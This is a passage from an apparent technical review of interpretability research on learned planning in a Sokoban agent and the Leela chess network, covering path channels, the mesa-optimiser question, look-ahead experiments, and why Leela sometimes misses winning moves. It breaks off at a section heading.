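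The reason is that activations in the path channels weaken a little at each extension and fade away after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* says that a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level. The appendix gives 1.2 for the same result, says that this factor also solved zigzags up to 25 by 25, and shows a plan on a 40-by-40 board getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. The smaller figure seems more likely to be right. In either case, strengthening the extension kernels fixed a failure that the researchers had traced to weak extension. Scaling all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well.

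The researchers also trained four more networks of the same design from different random starts. An automatic labelling program found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent paths in each, including both short-term and long-term channels. All four networks had extension kernels that work forward and backward, and most showed the same pattern of competition. These checks are rougher than the main analysis because the program's labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' hand labels for the original network. In the original network, the weights behind the competition took shape after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

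Much remains unexplained. Twenty-one channels have no labels, and the neat extension kernels are averages over many real ones, most of which are shifted or have an extra square or two. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain what makes it switch. Moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers tested each mechanism by itself, but nobody has measured how much of the network's performance the known parts provide, either by replacing the network with a program written from the explanation or by applying causal scrubbing to the whole account at once.

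It is also unclear how much the algorithm depends on the network's design. Taufeeque and colleagues could also read future box moves from a non-recurrent network trained on Sokoban. This network builds its plan layer by layer and starts again after each move, but they did not work out how it does this. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban suits a search from both ends unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

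### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to settle whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. As evidence, the paper lists what a search algorithm needs, including a model of what each action leads to and a value for choosing between plans, and points to both in the network.

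The extension kernels serve as the model of actions, usually called a *transition model*. They encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, and the negative values at walls rule out pushes that the game doesn't allow. The network learned this model from rewards alone. The model is only partial, because the kernels extend a route from square to square, whereas a conventional search program would compute the whole board after each push.

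According to the paper, the strength of the activations in the path channels serves as the value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, the kernels pass it along the route, and the network selects the route with the stronger activations. The same number therefore encodes both that a push belongs to a plan and how good that plan is. This may be why Taufeeque and colleagues searched for a separate value attached to each plan and did not find one.

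This value doesn't match the reward the network was trained on. That reward is +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step, so a value that matched it would be higher for shorter routes. In the path channels, a route's length doesn't directly affect its value. The network still usually settles on a short route because its two ends meet sooner, and the completed route then suppresses the alternatives.

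The researchers confirmed this by giving a long route a head start. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They set the initial activations so that each route was already represented except for its last two squares. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one had the stronger activation there, and the agent took it even though the six extra pushes reduced its reward by 0.6. When three squares were missing from the long route and two from the short one, the agent took the short one.

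The network does have information about path length. Like many agents of this kind, it has a second output that estimates future reward, which the training method uses. The researchers think the network computes this estimate roughly by counting the squares on the planned path. The estimate is only an output, though, and plays no part in choosing the route.

The network performs search by the definition used here, because it generates partial routes, weakens those that fail and selects among the rest. This goes beyond dead-end filling in mazes, which never involves selecting between two good paths. However, the network assesses routes crudely. It favours those that connect early and strongly, and when two are equal, a quirk in the weights determines which one it selects.

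The claim about the objective is weaker. No part of the network encodes a goal and scores plans against it. The aim of bringing boxes to targets comes from the kernels that start routes at targets and from the rules by which activation spreads. The resulting activation strength can be called a value function, as it is in the paper, and it does determine what the agent will do. But on a strict reading of "explicitly represented", the objective should be a part separate from the search that researchers could find and replace, and they have not found one in this network.

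On the broader reading, this is the clearest known example of a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment, and its objective differs from the training objective. The difference is harmless on ordinary levels, where the route that connects first is usually also the shortest. Researchers had to edit the network's activations to create a case where the two routes differed.

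## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela Chess Zero's network runs each of its 15 layers only once before it outputs a move. It is also much larger than most of the networks discussed earlier, with 109 million parameters, about 90 times as many as the tree-climbing transformer. Its developers trained it to win games rather than to be easy to study.

Leela's search routine uses the network to suggest moves and to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss in the resulting positions. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without this routine, but search still shaped what the network had learned. Its training games came from an earlier version of Leela that searched before every move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that the network learned to predict how often the search had visited each possible move. Training therefore rewarded it for predicting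 in one pass the result of a search through many positions. A network could do this by looking ahead itself, or by learning which moves searches usually visit most in a given kind of position.

Leela's developers still use one token per square. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a newer version of the design added more than 100 rating points to the full engine, which then beat Stockfish, usually the strongest chess program, in major tournaments.

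Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the player who starts a line makes its first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. A move's *target square* is the square where the piece lands.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A player can handle many chess positions well without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where simple rules fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They then ran a much weaker network from the Leela project, with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

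- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any move the player has to find.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was one expected continuation to look for inside Leela.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained, many of which involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece there.

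Activation patching also needs a corrupted version of each board. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for that move. From these, it chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities across all moves the least. The two boards then differ in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but has little effect on the weak network's, so patching should isolate whatever Leela does beyond simple rules.

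This selection makes look-ahead easier to find if it exists, but doesn't guarantee the result. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them after seeing the results. Because of the selection, the results describe a small and unusual set of positions. Jenner has said that the same mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

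In one of the puzzles, Black's king is in the corner on h8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. The white queen covers g8, so the king can't step aside, and Black has to capture the knight with the pawn next to it. This opens the h-column, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The knight sacrifice only makes sense because of the rook move that follows.

The corrupted board differs from the original at h6. This square lies between h4 and the king, so a piece there would block the rook's check. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted board, and measured how much the log-odds of the knight move fell. The square with the largest effect changed from layer to layer:

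| Part of the network | Most important square | Its role in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | h6 | where the two boards differ |
| Middle layers, around layer 10 | h4 | where the rook will give mate |
| Late layers | g6 | where the knight lands now |

The first and last rows would look the same in a network that never looked ahead. Early on, the activations differ only at h6. At the end, g6 has to matter because the output head computes each move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands. The middle row is surprising because h4 is an empty square that plays no part in the knight's move.

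The pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the first and third moves' targets and the corrupted square. These maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

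Individual puzzles vary a lot around the average. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. The opponent's target square also had no comparable effect when it differed from the player's. This may be because the opponent's best reply is too obvious to need much computation, or because losing information about it does not make the network rate the first move any lower.

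### Heads that connect the moves

If information about the rook's move is at h4 and the network needs it at g6, some component has to move it there. When the researchers patched the 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 connections between squares moved information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

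They then set only that connection to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a pass, so such a large effect from one is strong evidence that the connection matters in those puzzles.

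In most puzzles, though, the effect was smaller. In the 17% where the first and second moves have different targets, removing the other 4,095 connections did more damage than removing the single connection. L12H12 may therefore be specialised for sacrifices and exchanges.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the knight's move, 27 the bishop's and 29 the rook's. If the third move will put a rook on h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. To test this, the researchers used puzzles whose lines continue past the third move. They cut the connections leading from the third move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that would land there. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move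 itself.

This lowered the log-odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or cutting connections out of a random square, had little effect. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the piece, which is hard to explain if the heads only describe the current board. The rook's target square matters because a rook will act from it.

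### Reading the third move

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target. Its form copies the way an attention head scores a pair of squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the targets of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned in training. In the example, the probe compares the activations at g6 with those at every square and should give h4 the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right in 15%, so the probe's own training can't account for most of its accuracy.

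The figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation. Without those conditions, there would often be no single third move to predict.

Researchers have not gained control of the network through the probe. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt play, but so did other changes of similar size, and that the group had no results in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different move. Researchers could send the Sokoban agent down another route by editing its plan, but they have not redirected Leela's look-ahead, only damaged it in quite specific ways.

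### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz repeated these experiments on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. A move to a new square gets the next number, and a move to a square already used repeats that square's number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere.

This sorting shows that the earlier averages mix quite different cases. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more important when it doesn't.

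In five-move lines, patching the fifth move's target usually affected the choice of the first move. The size of the effect depended on how the last three moves fit together:

| Puzzle type | Moves three to five | Effect of the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
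| 11233 | The player captures the piece the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The third move's target has the same ranking in three-move puzzles, where 112 has the largest effect and 122 the smallest. L12H12 follows the pattern too. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's target to the targets of the third and first moves. The head therefore seems to respond to a relation between moves, such as a capture followed by a move elsewhere, rather than to a fixed number of moves ahead. The pattern has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head carries information from the third move, although the pattern predicts the fifth.

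Effects at the seventh move were small, and a probe for that move's target did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Seven moves is probably close to the limit of what Leela represents. That would be enough for a mate in four, since the player makes four of the seven moves.

Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the target squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square does not reveal, or it may not use it at all.

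### Two lines at once

All the experiments so far follow one line of play, so they don't show whether Leela searches. Leela could follow its most promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by a simple rule, without ever comparing two lines.

To test whether Leela compares alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found about 600 positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and was confident about what would follow either one. Damaging the third move's target square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. In positions where both lines had the 112 pattern, L12H12 carried information within each line but not between them.

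This is good evidence that Leela represents two continuations and that each supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because move probabilities sum to one, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves makes the other more likely. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles per group in the patching experiment.

Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, which the group tried on only a few puzzles and did not publish. In each puzzle, either of two first moves starts a winning attack. Disrupting one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as we'd expect if the network computes something like "the position is won if either attack works". The result would be more convincing if someone repeated the test on a large set of positions.

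On a generous definition, considering two candidate moves with a continuation each and picking the stronger move counts as a very small search. Lin and colleagues also report parallel reasoning in a newer Leela network. But none of these experiments shows a general tree search, in which the network would generate many branches, score the positions at their ends and pass the scores back to the first move. Jenner also thinks Leela is unlikely to contain a separate representation of the goal of winning that researchers could replace with a different goal.

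### Patterns that cover several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post announcing the results objected that even "look-ahead" might be too strong a term. Strong human players recognise many combinations at a glance. A network could similarly learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the enemy king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-column.

At first such a network would play the sacrifice too often, but with more training it would learn the exceptions. The sacrifice fails if Black has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4. To apply the pattern, the network has to determine whether the rook can land safely on h4, and it might well store the answer at h4 and then move it to g6. The patching, attention-head and probing experiments could then all give the results that Jenner and colleagues found, even though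 the network never played through the line.

The two accounts imply different behaviour in a new situation. Suppose no training game had included a bishop dropping back to block this kind of mate. A network that relied on the pattern would play the sacrifice anyway, while one that worked through the line would apply what it had learned about bishops and blocked checks and reject the sacrifice.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might detect the pattern only on these exact squares. It might also detect the mirror image on the other side of the board, or treat any pawn that shields its king from a rook as unable to capture. Each step makes the pattern more general, and enough steps produce something most people would call an algorithm. Jenner places a look-up table at one end of this scale and a tree search without heuristics at the other, with Leela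 somewhere in between.

Jenner sees the attention heads as evidence that Leela is far from being a look-up table, because the same heads handle future moves in a wide range of positions. Cruz's results strengthen this point, since one head treats moves three to five much like moves one to three, and unrelated memorised combinations would have no obvious reason to share that head. But the critic never claimed that the patterns were unrelated, and a network could build many specific patterns out of shared parts. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

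Part of the disagreement comes from how look-ahead is defined. Under the definition used here, a pattern that includes "rook to h4" and affects the choice of the knight move counts as look-ahead, however the network came to recognise it. The experiments show this kind of look-ahead convincingly for many of the selected puzzles, but they leave open whether Leela calculates the future move or recalls it as part of a familiar combination.

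### A test on composed problems

The critic then looked for signs of calculation in Leela's outputs. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* describes a test on chess problems composed as puzzles. These positions look unlike those in ordinary games, and composers try to make the first move hard to guess, so familiar patterns should help less. From 193,704 problems, the critic kept 1,895 in which White has exactly one winning move. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

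Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, and it solved those with longer mates more often than those with shorter ones. The critic expected that a calculating network would do worse on longer mates, as people and search programs do.

The critic also checked whether Leela's estimated winning chances reflected the solution. A player who has found a forced mate is nearly certain of winning. Leela's average estimate was only about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% in those it failed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the average estimate fell to zero even in problems Leela solved. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepted that the network might combine a lot of pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

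The result about length is the weaker of the two. The critic's own explanation is that short problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to include something clever. If so, length is a poor measure of difficulty. And if Leela looks ahead only about seven moves, counting both sides, it can't see the end of a mate that takes White more than four moves, so it would have to rely on other cues for those problems.

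*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports a similar finding in Maia-3, a related network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. Raising the rating shifted the computation behind a move into later layers, by about the same amount for mates in one, two and three. This only slightly supports the critic, because Litman measured how the computation moves as the rating rises, not how many layers a longer mate needs.

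Leela's low estimates of its winning chances are harder to dismiss. A mate in two takes three moves when both players' moves are counted, as Jenner does, which is well within the range where Leela seems to look ahead. Yet for the mates in two that Leela solved, its average estimated chance of winning was still around 40%. In many of these problems, Leela apparently chose the right move without representing that it wins.

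Jenner agreed with that reading but not with the conclusion. The problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. Jenner predicted that, in the composed problems, the weak network would often give the right moves a fair probability and patching would have smaller effects. In the selected puzzles, the future move does affect Leela's estimate of its winning chances. When the researchers repeated their experiments on that estimate, patching the third move's target and cutting the connection in L12H12 had much the same effects as on the choice of move.

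The critic had considered also filtering with a weaker network, but worried that people would call the test unfair because its problems would have been chosen for networks' failure to solve them. Each set of positions therefore favours one side. The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead provides only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

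*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of research on chess, distinguishes how good a decision is from evidence about how it was made, which can be behavioural or internal. The composed problems provide behavioural evidence, and they show that Leela's good moves often don't come from a completed calculation. They don't rule out that Leela sometimes looks ahead, and the patching experiments don't establish that it usually does. Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports similar patching and probing results in puzzles where Leela ends up playing the wrong move.

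### An experiment that would separate the two views

The critic proposed a better test, which requires training a new network both to choose the best move and to predict whether the position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove one type of mate from the examples for the prediction task but leave it in the examples for the move task. The network would then learn which moves to play in positions with that type of mate, without ever being trained to predict that they lead to mate.

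If Leela had learned separate patterns for the two tasks, it should fail to predict these mates. If it looks ahead, it could use its knowledge of good moves to follow the line to the checkmate at its end.

Jenner pointed out that if the missing type of mate is narrow, such as one arrangement of pieces, a pattern learner could fill the gap from similar mates. If the two tasks share most of the network, information could also pass from one to the other without any look-ahead. The missing type would therefore have to be broad, such as every mate along the opponent's back row, and the two outputs would need a good deal of separate computation. Jenner was unsure what would happen in that case, so either result would be informative.

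The example of the bishop on d2 suggests a variation. Researchers could remove every training position in which a piece retreats to block a particular kind of mate, but keep many in which pieces block checks in other ways. They would then test whether the network still plays the sacrifice when the block is available. If it rejects the sacrifice, patching could show whether information at the blocking square caused the rejection.

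Another proposal was to fine-tune Leela on *help mates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. The critic expected that a general look-ahead algorithm would adapt quickly, while stored patterns would be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn faster than a new network, but mainly because it could reuse its patterns. If so, fast learning would be consistent with either look-ahead or stored patterns.

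The missing-mate experiment needs control over the training data, which nobody has with a finished network like Leela. But training a new network is feasible. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a chess transformer that the researchers trained to play without search, using Stockfish to supply the right answers.

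## Why Leela sometimes finds the winning move and plays another

A chess network can look ahead correctly and still play a bad move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first partway through the network but not at the end. Their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigates why, using the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied.

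### A move from every layer

The ordinary logit lens skips the later layers, which is reasonable in networks whose layers only add to the residual stream. Leela's layers also rescale the whole stream after each addition. Each layer has two halves, the attention heads and the part that processes squares separately, and each half computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{LayerNorm}(\alpha h + F(h)).$$

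Here $h$ is the stream, $F(h)$ is what that half contributes and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. A stream that skipped the later layers would not be rescaled by them, so it would reach the output head in the wrong form.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept the later layers but set every $F(h)$ after the chosen layer to zero. The stream then goes through the remaining rescaling steps without gaining new information. They also dropped the fixed offsets that these steps normally add. Keeping the offsets changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They avoided the tuned lens because it learns to reproduce the final output, and they were looking for layers whose outputs differ from the final one.

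To measure how well each layer plays, the researchers held a tournament between players that always made one layer's top move. Numbering the layers from 0 to 14, they distinguish three phases:

| Phase | Layers | Rating at the end of the phase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | none | 351 | |
| Early | 0 to 5 | 993 | 642 |
| Middle | 6 to 10 | 1082 | 89 |
| Late | 11 to 14 | 2268 | 1186 |

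The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo, a gap that would normally give the stronger player about 97% of the points in a match. Bots that each played one layer's moves on Lichess showed a similar pattern of improvement across layers.

The lens shows only information that the output head can already use, so the layers in the flat middle phase may still be doing a lot. Playing strength starts to rise steeply at layer 12, where attention head L12H12 brings information about the future move to the current move's square.

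Playing strength rises fairly steadily through the layers, but the ranking of moves does not approach its final order gradually. The early layers' ranking correlates negatively with the final one, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In the GPT-2 language models, the same measure rises almost in a straight line.

Even in puzzles that Leela solves, the leading move can change several times between layers. In one of them, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and then mates with a rook on h6. The sacrifice leads after layer 6 with a probability of 27%. After layers 9 and 10, a queen check that loses the queen leads with almost 50%. After layer 12, the rook move to h6 leads, although it should come one turn later. In the final output, the sacrifice has 88%.

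### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the right first move has the highest probability after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when its turn came, so that Leela could finish the combination if given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, about 1% of the original collection, and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

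In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player at some point has less material than at the start. The solution's first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of them. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tested.

In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black in a lost position, nearly five pawns behind by Stockfish's estimate.

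| After layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

In the first row of the table, the winning move already leads after layer 0, far too early for the network to have worked out a mate. The early layers give high probabilities to captures and checks in general, and nearly all these solutions start with a capture or a check. A move can therefore rank first at an intermediate layer for superficial reasons. The jump to 88.3% at layer 12 is better evidence of look-ahead, but a puzzle can count as forgotten without such a jump.

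Leela's estimate of its winning chances comes from a separate output, the *value head*. When the researchers played moves on the board and gave Leela the resulting positions, the value head preferred the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example, it puts Black's winning chances at 99.8% after the capture on f1. But this test runs Leela again after the move has been made, so it doesn't show that Leela recognises the win while choosing a move. Before any move is made, the value head's average estimate in forgotten puzzles is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in the puzzles Leela solves.

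The low estimate roughly matches the average of the estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability Leela gives that move. For the forgotten puzzles, this average is 23.0%. The right move has a probability of 16.9% and leads to positions with winning chances of 75.7%, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points.

In the test with composed chess problems, low winning estimates on problems Leela solved were taken as a sign that it had not calculated. If the estimate behaves like an average over the moves Leela might play, it will be fairly low whenever the right move is only a narrow favourite. This possibility weakens the argument, but it is not evidence that Leela did calculate.

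### Signs of look-ahead in the failures

The researchers repeated the main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and measured how each intervention changed the log-odds of the right move, which Leela does not play.

Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Look-ahead counted as present if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square, which was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 usable puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

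Cutting the connection in head L12H12 from the third move's target square to the first move's target square lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as in the original experiments. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In the example, it lowered the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

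These results show that information about the future move still supports the right first move. To test whether that information had also put the move in first place, the researchers cut the connection in L12H12 in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move led after layer 13. The move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. When they also cut a similar connection in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4%.

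Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but in more than half of the puzzles the right move kept its lead without either connection. In some of these, a general preference for captures and checks may have been enough to keep it ahead.

### A late preference for safe moves

The replacement moves suggested that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, the researchers needed a number for safety, and they took it from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the chess program whose evaluation adds up formulas that people wrote for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature $c$, they calculated

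$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

where $s$ is the present position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the lens gives the move at layer $\ell$. The result is the average change in the feature if one picks moves with that layer's probabilities.

Suppose one move raises king safety by 20 points and the only alternative lowers it by 10. A layer that gives the safe move 25% probability scores 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5, and a layer that gives it 75% scores 12.5.

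On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the probabilities shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Playing strength also rises most in these layers, so a preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games.

The measure shows only that safety and the late layers are correlated, so the researchers used steering to test for a causal effect. They calculated which small change to the activations after a given layer would most alter the final output's score for a feature, and averaged it over all the positions and squares. This gave one vector of 768 numbers, which they added to or subtracted from the activations at every square. They computed the vectors from ordinary games, not puzzles.

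Leela did best when the vector, applied after layer 13, made it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved about 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting.

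As a control, the researchers tested 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each as they had for the safety vectors. The safety vectors did much better than the average random direction. The researchers also used half of the general puzzles to choose the best feature, layer and strength, then tested that choice on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits, and the chosen feature was a safety feature every time.

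The control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would help as much. A harder objection is that steering may just make Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are usually captures, checks or sacrifices. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover.

The researchers partly addressed this by measuring how well each of Stockfish's features distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that distinguished them more clearly were also somewhat better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. However, three of the four safety features worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

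Steering in an early layer gives the most specific evidence of an override. A vector that favours exposing the opponent's king, applied after layer 2, recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. In these puzzles, the right move's probability hardly changed through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in its log-odds appeared only in the last layer. The vector therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the last layer's suppression of the winning move. If it had made the network calculate better, the improvement should have appeared earlier.

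### The target that training would have set

If the searches that Leela's network learned to imitate also rank the safe moves higher in these positions, the last layer is imitating them correctly and the training objective is causing the mistake.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training games on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the winning move. The positions most likely never came up in training, and the researchers suggest that a preference that is sensible in the usual positions carried over to these exceptions.

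They also built a version of the full engine that takes its move probabilities from layer 13, the second-to-last layer, and gave both versions searches of different sizes. The figures are the shares of puzzles in which the engine played the right move:

| Positions searched | Forgotten: last layer | Forgotten: layer 13 | Solved: last layer | Solved: layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
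| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | nearly 100% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | nearly 100% | 99.6% |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles, since by definition the last layer fails every forgotten puzzle and succeeds on every solved one. The later rows are more informative. Search corrects most of the failures, but it has to examine more positions when it starts from the last layer's probabilities. With 2,048 positions, both versions play the right move in about 99% of forgotten puzzles. If the network were used without search, these failures would not be corrected.

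### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in a newer Leela network by breaking its computation into features. They used transcoders and comparable substitutes for the attention heads. An attention feature moves one kind of information between squares, such as which squares a bishop controls. Each substitute has 16,384 features per layer, 30 of which are active on any one square.

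The newer network solves 99.6% of mates in one, but Lin and colleagues examined a position in which it gave a higher probability to another move. White can give mate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 supports the queen, and a black knight on g7 stops Black's rook from defending h7. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn, which is check but not mate.

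The network represents the facts that make the queen's move checkmate. Strongly suppressing three features that carry information about the bishop's control to h7 lowered the move's probability from 28.8% to 0.7%. Copying a feature for the black rook's defence from g7 to h7 instead, as if the rook protected the pawn, lowered the probability to 9.3%.

White's own pawn on g2 lowered the probability of the queen move, even though the pawn has no part in the mate. Removing it raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving it in place but switching off a single feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

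Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which biases the network towards cautious moves. The intervention shows convincingly that the pawn feature makes the network less likely to play the mating move, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker. They tested two of the proposed steps between the pawn and the decision. Suppressing a feature linked to queen exchanges raised the mating move's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, and making g7 look vulnerable to a rook attack lowered the pawn capture's probability from 35.8% to 32.6%. Most of the jump to 90.6% must come from something else. Capturing a knight with check is also hardly a cautious move, so this case only loosely matches the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles.

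They also compared how the network computes its two leading moves. For each move, they took the 100 features with the most influence on its probability, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. Across ordinary positions, the average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Features for the same move also affected one another far more than they affected features for the other move.

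The network therefore appears to process candidate moves largely in parallel, which agrees with Cruz's evidence that Leela represents two lines at once. Part of this separation between moves comes from the design, because the output head scores each move from its starting and landing squares. Parallel processing also doesn't show that the network compares the moves' consequences, since separate sets of learned patterns could support different moves in parallel too.

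### An algorithm need not decide the output

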